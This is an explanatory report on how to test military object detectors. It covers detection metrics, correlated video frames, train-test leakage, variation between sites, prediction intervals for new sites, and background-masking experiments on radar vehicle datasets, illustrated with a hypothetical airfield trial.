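# Validating military object detectors: what a field test at one airfield can and cannot show

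## What military object detectors do and how they are tested

An object detector is software that draws boxes around objects in an image or video frame. Each box has a class label, such as "person" or "drone", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer or operator sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The images can come from ordinary cameras, thermal cameras, which record heat, or radar. Almost all current detectors are neural networks. A computer adjusts the network's many numerical settings until its boxes match those that people have drawn on a large set of example images, so nobody has to write rules for what a person looks like.

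Armed forces use detectors for base security, reconnaissance, drone defence and help with targeting. By October 2024, the US Army's Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky had spent eight months testing Scylla, a program that searches the feeds of existing cameras and drones for intruders and weapons and alerts the guards (Kocher, 2024, *A new tool for intruder detection*). The US National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) lists reconnaissance, where software searches large amounts of sensor data for possible threats, and the tracking of vehicles or individuals as targets. In drone defence, the detector has to first find the drone, then find it again whenever the tracking software loses it (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*). *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens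 and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on people and vehicles with the aim of supporting military decisions and partly autonomous operations.

Errors are more serious in some of these jobs than in others. If a detector mistakenly flags a deer, a guard only has to glance at the screen. But the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on systems for the Department of the Air Force, warns that a mislabelled object could inform a targeting decision.

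Developers and testers divide their labelled images into three sets, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre that works for the US defence department, explains the purpose of each. Developers use the training data to train the network, and commonly hold back 10 to 20% of those images as validation data to choose between versions of the model. The test data are not used in either step, and ideally a separate evaluator keeps them. The laboratory advises against reusing test images in later tests once a developer has received them to score its own model, because they are no longer unseen.

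Randomly splitting video frames puts near-copies of the training images into the test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Testers avoid this by assigning each recording (one continuous video or flight) entirely to one set. A stricter split does the same with each site (one physical place with its own terrain, buildings and light). One of the thermal drone collections that Lenhard and colleagues used has training images from a harbour and test images from a university campus. The campus is a held-out site, meaning that no image from it was used in training or tuning.

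### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a detector, a person first draws the true box around every object in the test images. Testers then compare the detector's boxes with the true ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. A detector's box counts as a hit if its IoU passes a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

That threshold is harder to meet for small objects. Suppose a distant drone's true box is 8 pixels on a side, and the predicted box is the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The overlap is 6 × 6 = 36 pixels, the combined area is 64 + 64 − 36 = 92, and the IoU is 0.39. The same error on a box 80 pixels on a side gives an IoU of 0.91. At a threshold of 0.5, the small predicted box counts as a false alarm and the drone as a miss, although an operator would see the box almost on top of the drone.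 Large objects can have a similar problem. Liezenga and colleagues found that their annotators had included the gun barrel in the true box of a military vehicle, while the detector left it out. They doubted that the lost overlap mattered in an operation, where finding the vehicle at all counts most.

After deciding which boxes are hits, testers count the hits, misses and false alarms. For example, a detector might find 90 of the 100 people in a set of images, miss the other 10, and draw 30 boxes where there is nobody.

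| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | share of real objects found | 90 / (90 + 10) | 90% |
| Miss rate | share of real objects not found | 10 / (90 + 10) | 10% |
| Precision | share of reported detections that are correct | 90 / (90 + 30) | 75% |
| False discovery rate | share of reported detections that are wrong | 30 / (90 + 30) | 25% |

Precision depends on how many people appear in the images. If the same number of images had contained only 10 people, and the detector had found 9 of them and again drawn 30 false boxes, its recall would still be 90% but its precision would be 9/39, or 23%. The same software can therefore have high precision on a busy test range and low precision on a quiet perimeter.

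None of these measures uses true negatives, the places where a detector correctly drew no box. An image contains an unlimited number of such places, so true negatives have no useful meaning here, as *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) notes. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, therefore has no definite value for a detector. The word still appears in official statements, such as one in which Joint Base San Antonio quoted the depot's security systems manager as saying that Scylla had shown "a probability of detection above 96% accuracy standards". Probability of detection is a form of recall and does not measure precision.

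Researchers usually rank detectors by average precision (AP). Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds (*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors*, 2021). A perfect detector scores 1. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP, and either figure should be reported with its IoU threshold.

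AP is convenient for comparing models, but it can mislead a buyer, who will run the software at only one confidence threshold. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven detectors from the widely used YOLO family on one set of thermal drone videos and tested them on other recordings from the same collection. The detector with the lowest mAP (0.648 at an IoU threshold of 0.25) also had the lowest miss rate, 42%, but 37% of its detections were wrong (its false discovery rate). A larger model had an mAP of 0.747 and a false discovery rate of only 3%, but it missed 54% of the drones. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the smaller model's low miss rate to a more permissive operating point, not to better detection, and the larger model might well catch more drones at a lower threshold. Because mAP alone does not show these differences, *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), another study of drone detection, also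 reports miss rate and false discovery rate.

### From frames to alarms

A false-alarm rate per frame is a poor guide to how many false alarms guards will have to respond to, because even a low rate can produce many. At 10 frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm in 10,000 frames amounts to 3.6 an hour, or about 86 a day. Fifteen such cameras would produce 54 an hour.

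Official limits on unwanted alarms are set per day. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025) allows an exterior perimeter sensor an average of one false alarm and three nuisance alarms a day. A false alarm is one for which nobody can determine a cause, while a nuisance alarm has an identifiable harmless cause, such as an animal or the weather. For sensors that watch a wide area, the limits are three false alarms and 15 nuisance alarms. The same document requires a probability of detection of at least 95%, and does not class video analytics as a primary intrusion sensor on a par with the established types.

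The figure of 3.6 an hour assumes that every false detection raises its own alarm, but practical systems filter detections first. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system that treats a detection as an event only after several frames confirm it. Such a filter removes sporadic errors but helps much less with a bush that looks like a crouching person in every frame. A buyer therefore cannot work out alarms per hour from the frame rate and has to ask for the complete system's figure.

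Recall per frame has the same weakness. *Automatic Event Detection for Signal-based Surveillance* (2016) gives an example with two events, each two frames long. One algorithm detects both frames of one event and neither frame of the other, while a second algorithm detects one frame of each. Both have a per-frame recall of 50%, but only the second detects both events. Security testers therefore tend to count events. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Electronic Security System Acceptance Testing* (2023) bases its test of the probability of detection on intrusion attempts, and suggests an endurance run of 5 to 10 days for video systems that use AI.

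### Distribution shift

All these measures describe a detector's performance on the test images. Conditions in service can differ from those in the training or test data. This difference is called distribution shift, and it takes several forms. The National Academies treat it as certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data.

The background can change from one site to another. One detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed 22% of drones in open-sky scenes and 68% in urban scenes. Drone size and thermal contrast may also have differed between those scenes, so the background may not explain the whole gap. A detector may also rely on a background cue, a feature of the surroundings that it uses in place of the object itself, and that cue can be absent at a new site.

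A new sensor can change the image even when the scene stays the same. Thermal cameras convert heat readings into shades of grey, and many rescale those shades from frame to frame. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, the contrast jumped and the detector stopped detecting a drone that was still plainly visible in the following frames.

The mix of objects can also change. Overall recall is an average weighted by how often each kind of object appears, so it changes with the proportions even if recall for each kind stays the same. There may also be objects of kinds that were missing from the detector's training data. The detector can only give such an object one of its existing labels or leave it unmarked. The drone detector just mentioned marked an aircraft as a drone and missed the real drone in the same image.

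In practice these changes tend to occur together. Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors trained on civilian pictures on 3,316 military frames from one site in France and another in Norway. The best reached an AP of 29% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The frames contained tanks and other armoured vehicles, snow, partly hidden objects and many very small ones, so the low score cannot be attributed to any one of these. To separate the causes, testers need an out-of-distribution test, in which they deliberately include conditions missing from the training data, preferably one at a time. MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests testing with new sensors and new threats, and would accept a lower score when conditions differ greatly from the training data.

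### Developmental and operational tests

Armed forces distinguish two kinds of test. A developmental test checks whether a system meets its specification. An operational test checks whether typical users can carry out the mission with the system in realistic conditions. The National Academies describe the US Air Force's traditional sequence, in which a system had to pass its developmental tests before it went on to operational ones, and passing those cleared it for use in the field. The Academies argue that this strict division does not suit AI, because developers keep retraining the models as conditions change and each new version needs testing again.

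Recall measured on stored images is developmental evidence about only one component of the system. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, distinguish tests of the model alone, tests of the whole system with the model built in, and checks after deployment. They found much less research on the whole system and on deployment than on the model. A detector with excellent recall can still fail an operational test because the alarm reaches the guard too late, or because the guard has stopped paying attention to alarms.

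Testing against a specification also favours repeatability over variety. For infrared, microwave and fence sensors, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers specifies a "test intruder" who by default is 178 to 183 cm tall and weighs 80 to 85 kg. This makes results comparable between installations, but reveals little about how well the sensors detect a child or a man on crutches.

A system is fit for service if it performs well enough for its stated use across its operating domain, the written set of places, seasons, sensors, objects and people for which it is approved. Judging fitness draws on both kinds of test, and official approval rules determine who makes the judgement and on what evidence. A good test result at one site is not enough. In May 2024, the depot in Kentucky widened its trial to areas with dense vegetation and with traffic in the background (Putnam, 2024, *Huntsville Center begins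 phase 2 of testing AI security systems at BGAD*). Five months later, Kocher still wrote that it was too early to say whether other posts would get the software.

### A hypothetical airfield test

This report uses one hypothetical example throughout. A company tests a person detector at one airfield in a temperate country. It makes 40 recordings of 250 frames each, with one person in every frame, which gives 10,000 appearances to detect. The person wears a green uniform in 80% of them and a high-visibility vest in the other 20%.

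| Clothing | Appearances | Found | Missed | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green uniform | 8,000 | 7,760 | 240 | 97% |
| High-visibility vest | 2,000 | 1,840 | 160 | 92% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,600 | 400 | 96% |

The buyer reads "96% recall" and wants to use the detector in a dry, built-up region among civilians.

At 10 frames a second, the 10,000 frames amount to less than 17 minutes of video. The recall is the same whether the 400 misses are spread over all 40 recordings or concentrated in just two, which is one reason why the 96% is less certain than it looks, even for the airfield. The test also provides almost no information about false alarms in an empty scene, since every frame has a person in it. A single false alarm in the entire test would correspond to the 3.6 an hour worked out above.

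In the new region, walls, rubble and parked cars replace grass and runway, and the people dress differently. The buyer can't calculate recall there from the table, because most of the civilians will wear neither uniforms nor vests, and the test contains no images of people dressed as they are. If only the proportions changed, to 20% in uniform and 80% in vests, the table would give the new recall: 0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 92% = 93%.

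## What the statistics of a single-site test allow

The detector in the airfield example found the person in 9,600 of 10,000 frames, a recall of 96%. If every frame were an independent trial, like a separate coin toss, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. The frames are not independent, so the real margin is much wider, even for recall at this one airfield.

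### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 trials

A detector that misses a crouching person in one frame will probably miss the same person a tenth of a second later. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Hits and misses therefore come in long runs, and each further frame of the same scene adds little information.

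Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. If each recording has m frames, and the results of two frames from the same recording have a correlation of r, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals the number of frames divided by the design effect. The airfield test has 40 recordings of 250 frames each.

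| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.4 points |
| 0.1 | 25.9 | 386 | ±2.0 points |
| 0.5 | 125.5 | 80 | ±4.3 points |
| 1 | 250 | 40 | ±6.1 points |

r depends on how the 400 misses are spread across the recordings. If the detector missed 10 frames in every recording, r would be about zero and the margin would stay at 0.4 points. If it missed 200 frames in each of two recordings and none in the other 38, r would be about 0.8 and the margin about 5.4 points. The company should therefore supply the recall for each recording as well as the total.

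Filming at twice the frame rate would not help, because with r at 0.5, 20,000 frames from the same 40 recordings still give an effective sample of 80. Doubling the recordings to 80 would raise the effective sample to about 160 and cut the margin to 3 points.

Testers can also allow for the correlation without calculating r, by resampling whole recordings. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict how a video will continue, had 27,000 trials from 704 videos. It drew 704 videos at random, allowing repeats, kept all the trials from each one, and recalculated the score. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The resulting intervals were up to 2.12 times as wide as those from resampling single trials. By the formula above, a ratio of 2.12 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09, which would widen the airfield margin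 from 0.4 to 1.9 points. Consecutive frames of one person are probably more strongly correlated than that.

Other fields have the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), on tests of language models, found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. *Social Signal Bench* (2026), a test of software that recognises signals such as stress in video and audio, gives simulated margins of 0.172 for 10 recordings, 0.127 for 20 and 0.092 for 40, so quadrupling the recordings roughly halved the margin.

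Whether a test supports any conclusion can depend on what is counted as one independent observation. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars with LiDAR, a laser scanner. They set a confidence rule under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept false detections within a limit under another, such as rain. Of 240 such tests, 168 gave a clear answer when they counted each frame as independent, but only five did when they counted each whole recording as independent.

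Even recordings may not be fully independent. Patel and Jung point out that many of theirs came from the same drive, sharing a vehicle, a day and the weather. If the company filmed all 40 airfield recordings in one afternoon with the same three volunteers, the true margin could exceed the 6.1 points in the last row of the table.

### Near-duplicates in training and test data

Correlation between frames is a bigger problem when a developer randomly splits them between training and test data. Suppose the company had trained its detector on footage from the same airfield, randomly assigning 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing. Nearly every test frame has neighbours a tenth of a second before and after it. The chance that both neighbours also went into the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of the test frames would have a near-duplicate in the training data.

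Researchers call it leakage when identical or nearly identical images appear in both the training and test sets. A network can score well on leaked images by remembering them, and *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies. The problem also occurs outside video. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, 75% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set under a random split. Assigning each group of near-duplicates to one side of the split reduced this to zero.

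Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how much leakage can inflate a detector's score. They took seven driving sequences, trained a YOLO detector on five and tested it on the other two, which held 1,790 images. They then replaced training images with copies of test images in steps of 10%, retraining the detector each time.

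| Share of test images copied into training | mAP | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.486 | 0.469 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.563 |
| 50% | 0.760 | 0.680 |
| 100% | 0.835 | 0.800 |

The duplicates were exact copies, so near-duplicates might inflate a score less. Still, the detector appeared to find 80% of objects when its recall on unseen sequences was 47%. A wider margin of error can't correct for this, because leakage only raises the score.

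Splitting the data by recording removes most near-duplicates between the training and test sets, but both sets still come from the same site. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026), a study of drones in thermal video, kept each sequence within a single split but cautions that the scenes may still not be independent. Accuracy can be much lower at new sites. In *UrbanIng-V2X*, Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) report an mAP of 38.2% on new recordings from road junctions in the training data, and an average of 24.2% at junctions outside it.

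### Variation within a site and between sites

If the company avoided leakage and made thousands of recordings at the airfield on many different days, it would know the detector's recall there almost exactly. But the buyer wants to use the detector somewhere else, and needs to know how much recall varies from one site to another. Recordings from one airfield can't show that, just as measuring one soldier's height a thousand times can't show how much height varies among soldiers.

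When a test at one site is used to estimate average recall across all sites, more recordings at that site reduce the within-site variation, which comes from the particular recordings the testers happened to make, but not the between-site variation, which comes from real differences in recall between places. With a margin of 4.3 points, the standard error within the airfield is about 2.2 points. If recall varied between sites with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the estimated average would be √(10² + 2.2²), or 10.2 points. Unlimited recordings at the airfield would reduce this only to 10.0.

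The airfield test also cannot show whether the standard deviation between sites is 1, 10 or 30 points. A standard deviation measures how far results lie from their mean, so estimating it requires results from at least two sites. The company could usefully compare areas within the airfield, such as a runway, a fence line and a car park. But these areas share a climate, a camera type and probably a set of volunteers, so the spread between them would probably understate the spread between airfields, and even more so the spread between an airfield and a town.

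The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in its *New Report* (2026), between accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it accounts for the choice of questions. NIST's examples are language models, but in a field test, sites can take the place of questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state which populations and settings its findings cover, and treats a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, raise the same concern about US military testing, where small samples and controlled conditions make it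 hard to generalise to other operational conditions.

### Predicting recall at a new site

With results from several sites, a tester can calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the result at one more site of the same kind. A confidence interval for the average is different because it only shows how precisely the average is known, and a detector with a well-established average recall of 84% could still perform very poorly at one site in ten.

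The method comes from medicine, where researchers combine trials from different hospitals. If k sites have a mean recall of M and a standard deviation of s, and each had a test of similar size, the 95% prediction interval is

M ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the root stands for the new site's own deviation from the average, and 1/k for the uncertainty in the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large when k is small, because a few results give a poor estimate of s.

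Suppose the company tests its detector at five sites and finds recalls of 96%, 91%, 84%, 78% and 71%. The mean is 84% and the standard deviation 10 points. For five sites t is 2.78, so the half-width is 2.78 × 10 × √1.2, or about 30 points. With the same standard deviation, other numbers of sites would give these half-widths:

| Sites | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | cannot be calculated |
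| 2 | 156 points |
| 3 | 50 points |
| 5 | 30 points |
| 10 | 24 points |
| 30 | 21 points |

Going from two sites to five narrows the interval a great deal, but going from ten to thirty barely changes it. While the standard deviation stays at 10, the half-width can't fall below about 20 points, however many sites the company tests. To narrow it further, the company would have to make the detector more consistent or restrict it to a narrower range of sites.

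Statisticians disagree about the multiplier. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) uses k − 1 degrees of freedom, as here. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter introduced the interval with k − 2 in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009). Using k − 2 would widen the five-site half-width to 35 points, but Mátrai, Kói and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for it in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026). They also warn that the 95% is commonly misread. It is an average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, and any one interval may cover far more or far less than 95% of new settings. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all new settings and a minority cover much less.

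The five-site interval runs from 54% to 114%, but recall can't exceed 100%, and a site can fall much further below the average than it can rise above it. The usual remedy is to calculate the interval in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the recall, and then convert it back. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they stretch the scale near 100%, where an improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of misses. The converted interval runs from 29% to 99%. Its lower end is far below the worst of the five results because the site with 96% recall is a long way from the others in log-odds, which increases the estimated spread.

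Snell, Ensor and colleagues offer some support for this choice in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (2017). They simulated medical prediction models in 1,000 settings at a time and examined the C-statistic, which measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. The C-statistic's distribution across settings was often lopsided, and converting it to log-odds brought the distribution much closer to the bell-shaped curve the formula assumes. They also cite a case in which the original scale fitted better, so testers should check both scales if they have enough sites. A site with 100% recall needs special treatment because its log-odds are infinite.

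All of this assumes that the new site resembles the tested ones. If the five sites were all temperate airfields, the interval applies to a sixth temperate airfield but not to the dry, built-up region the buyer has in mind.

### When every tested site passes

Approval decisions often depend on whether a detector passes or fails a test. Suppose a detector passes at a site if its recall there is at least 90%, and it passes at all n randomly chosen sites. If it would fail at a share q of all sites, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this chance falls to 5%.

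| Sites tested, all passing | Share of all sites that could still fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a detector passes at one randomly chosen site, the upper bound on the share of sites where it would fail is 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is because a detector that would fail at 95% of sites would still pass at a randomly chosen one 5% of the time. One pass therefore can't rule out a failure rate that high, but it doesn't show that such a rate is likely.

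Before data collection begins, Patel and Jung use the same formula to work out how much data a test needs. The number of sites required is roughly 3 divided by the share of failures the buyer will tolerate, provided no site fails. If one of ten sites fails, the bound rises from 26% to 39%. Showing that at most 5% of sites fail would take 59 sites if none of them failed and 93 if one did.

Few armed forces will test a detector at 59 sites. The prediction interval needs fewer because it uses the actual recall at each site, but unlike the pass/fail bound, it depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution of recall across sites. A buyer with a short list of intended sites can also test fewer. An army with 20 bases could test the detector at all of them. If it instead picks ten at random and the detector passes at all ten, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the detector would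 fail at no more than three of the 20.

This bound assumes that the test sites were chosen at random, and they seldom are. Testers need permission to fly drones, safe ground for volunteers, power, and staff who can host them, and airfields tend to have all four. Suppose 40% of the intended sites are built-up, but all the tested sites are open. If the detector passes at ten open sites, the upper bound on its failure rate at open sites is 26%, but it might still fail at every built-up site. The overall bound is therefore 0.6 × 26% + 40%, or about 56%. Testing more open sites could not bring it below 40%.

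Selective reporting has a similar effect. A company that tries 15 sites and presents only the ten where its detector passed cannot validly claim the 26% bound. Choosing difficult sites can help the buyer, since a detector that passes in rubble and fog may well pass in an open field. But that inference depends on knowing which sites are difficult, and this has to be argued separately because the formula doesn't show it.

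### When one site is enough

Much of this is irrelevant if the software will only ever run at the airfield where the company tested it. For a fixed installation, such as a set of perimeter cameras, variation between sites doesn't matter because nobody needs to predict performance at a new site. It would even make sense to train the detector on footage from those cameras, since the background will be the same in service. The company would still have to use each recording for either training or testing, not both.

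But a place changes over time. Forty recordings from one week in June sample only that week, so they contain no snow, long autumn grass or low winter sun. Patel and Jung stress that a statistical guarantee covers only data with the same mix of distances, weather and locations as the test data. For a fixed installation, the calculations above therefore apply to days, seasons and separate camera views instead of sites. One site can be enough if the test covers the whole year and every camera position. A replacement camera or a retrained model would require another test.

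One site can also be enough to find a fault. Suppose the contract requires a recall of at least 90% at every site, and the detector reaches 60% at the airfield. With an effective sample of 80, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true recall there is almost certainly below 90%. That is enough to fail the detector without testing it at a second site. Patel and Jung note that their minimum sample applies only to showing that a system meets a limit, and that a few units with many errors can show that it doesn't. This is a good reason to begin with a cheap, convenient site.

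A failure at one site reveals little about how common such failures are. By the same reasoning as before, one failure at a randomly chosen site shows with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of sites would fail. The cause may also be local, such as a badly mounted camera. If the detector passes, the test has checked only for faults that could appear at an airfield.

The hardest claim to judge is that differences between sites don't matter for a particular detector. If that were true, the airfield result would apply everywhere. The claim amounts to a value for the standard deviation between sites, so a buyer can calculate how much the margin for a new site depends on that value. If the airfield's 96%, with its margin of 4.3 points, is used as the prediction for a new site, the new site's margin would be about 5 points for a standard deviation of 1 point, 15 for 5, and 28 for 10. These figures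 treat the standard deviation as known, which is why the last margin is slightly narrower than the interval from five sites.

The value has to come from somewhere other than the airfield test. It might come from the way the system works, because a camera that only ever views a plain, evenly lit corridor wall will see much the same background in any building. It might also come from earlier tests of the same detector at many sites, if nobody has retrained it since. For outdoor detectors, the available results give little reason to assume a small value. Sekaran and colleagues measured mAP ranging from 19.1% to 28.9% across three junctions in one German city, with each junction left out of the training data for the run that tested it. The thermal drone detector mentioned earlier also missed far more drones in urban scenes than against open sky, though the background may not be the only cause.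 A seller who wants a buyer to accept a standard deviation of 1 point between an airfield and a town would need direct evidence for it.

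## Experiments that hide the object or the background

If a detector relies on background cues, its good results at the airfield may depend on grass and runway that a town doesn't have. This is one of many reasons recall can vary between sites. Testers can look for it without visiting a second site by hiding part of each image and measuring how well the detector still performs.

Most of this work uses classifiers and radar images. A classifier receives a small image cropped around one object and picks a label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly.

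### Four versions of every image

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, placed a square of fixed size over the vehicle in each cropped image and made four versions:

- the whole image
- the background only, with the square blacked out
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square blacked out
- the mask only, a map of which pixels the square covers, with no radar image at all

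Shaya then trained a separate network on each version and tested it on images masked in the same way.

The whole-image score is the usual benchmark result. The background-only score measures how much the surroundings reveal about the type of vehicle. If they revealed nothing, and there were ten equally common types, the network would guess correctly 10% of the time. The vehicle-only score shows whether the network can identify the vehicle type without the surroundings.

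The mask-only score tests the method by measuring how well a network can classify vehicles from the mask alone. If the square fitted each vehicle tightly, a network could tell a bus from a car by the size of the square. A fixed size prevents this, but the network could still use the square's position if one type of vehicle tended to sit off-centre.

The square has to be large enough to hide the whole vehicle in the background-only version, but a large square also includes a lot of ground in the vehicle-only version. In one of Shaya's experiments, the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was 45 × 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the "vehicle only" area was not vehicle.

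### MSTAR and its repeated background

The best-known case is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images of ten types of military vehicle that US defence research agencies released in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed picture by day or night. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies on recognising targets in such images still rely on MSTAR.

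In the standard test, networks train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and are tested on 3,203 taken at 15°. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that both sets show exactly the same vehicles, in the same configuration and in the same places. The ground around each vehicle is therefore the same in training and in the test.

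Liu and colleagues report that the MSTAR collection covered three grasslands, but that most of the public images come from one location. Researchers often simplify this to a single grass field. A perfectly uniform field would not help a network tell vehicles apart, so the more likely problem is that each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, which the network could use to identify it. Shaya notes that the collection details that might settle this are not public.

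Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well on the MSTAR data set by exploiting clutter, the radar term for echoes from the surroundings. According to Shaya, they cautioned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and reached more than 40% accuracy. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf listed the repeated background as one of the data set's major flaws. They also noted that researchers who tried to crop it out had used different crop sizes, so their images contained different amounts of ground and their results were hard to compare.

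Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt, a modern network already trained on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 99.1% on whole images and 73.3% when the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image were blacked out, leaving only a border 16 pixels wide. Blacking out a smaller 64 × 64 square, which is still larger than the vehicles at roughly 40 × 40 pixels, gave 74.9%, so the useful information was spread through the clutter and not concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch reached 39.9% from a border 8 pixels wide.

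With only the vehicle visible, the network scored 98.5%. A network can therefore score nearly perfectly without the surroundings and still score high without the vehicle, so we cannot tell from the 99.1% which of the two it used.

Masking images only at test time comes closer to answering that question. In 2020 Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained one network on whole MSTAR images, then blacked out the vehicle, its radar shadow or the clutter in the test images, using masks that followed the outline of each region (*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*).

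| Visible in the test image | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered the network's score almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but part of the drop may come from the black patches, which were not in its training images. Shaya's vehicle-only network was trained on blacked-out images and scored 98.5%, compared with 34% here, although it was also a newer network and the square left visible around the vehicle included some shadow and ground. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the hidden areas with artificial clutter instead of black. Masking images only at test time shows what a trained network depends on, but the unfamiliar patches distort the result. Retraining on masked images shows what usable information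 the visible areas contain.

Results also varied widely between vehicles, which the averages don't show. The network recognised the ZSU, an air defence vehicle, 99% of the time from the vehicle alone. It recognised the BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier, 70% of the time from clutter alone but only 6% from the vehicle alone. It recognised the ZIL truck 97% of the time from clutter alone, but this may mean very little, because Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network may choose "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain.

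They also note that some radar echoes bounce off both the ground and the vehicle before returning, and these can appear in the image outside the vehicle's outline. What looks like background may therefore carry real information about the vehicle's shape, which could explain part of the effect. It probably explains little of Shaya's 73.3%, since the accuracy hardly changed when the hidden square grew from 64 to 96 pixels.

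It is less clear whether the clutter in MSTAR raises or lowers a network's score. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that two older networks were less accurate when more of the surroundings were visible. Shaya's network did slightly better with the surroundings than without them. The two studies used different networks and training methods, and results on MSTAR alone cannot show how the networks would perform elsewhere.

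### What happens in new scenes

ATRNet-STAR, the newer data set that Liu and colleagues built in China, makes that test possible. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and used 97,375.

Shaya first used the standard split, which divides the images at random, with up to 800 training images for each type of vehicle. The second experiment used an official split by scene, with the network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on a factory, an urban area and woodland. Random guessing would give 2.5% accuracy.

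| Input | Random split | Training scenes | New scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Mask only | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

In the training scenes, accuracy was about 2 points higher on whole images than on the vehicle alone, but in the new scenes it was 8 points lower. It was lower in all three new scenes, by 8.6 points at the factory, 8.0 in the urban area and 3.9 in woodland. The background cues in these scenes led the network to wrong answers.

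Even so, background cues account for only a small part of the drop, since removing the surroundings recovered 8 of the 74 points lost between the old scenes and the new ones. The square mask still included a good deal of ground, so a tighter one might recover more. The vehicles may also look different in radar images when they are among buildings and trees. And the training images had little variety, since 78% came from the sandstone scene. The bare-soil scene contained only 11 of the 40 types, so the other 29 appeared only in the sandstone scene.

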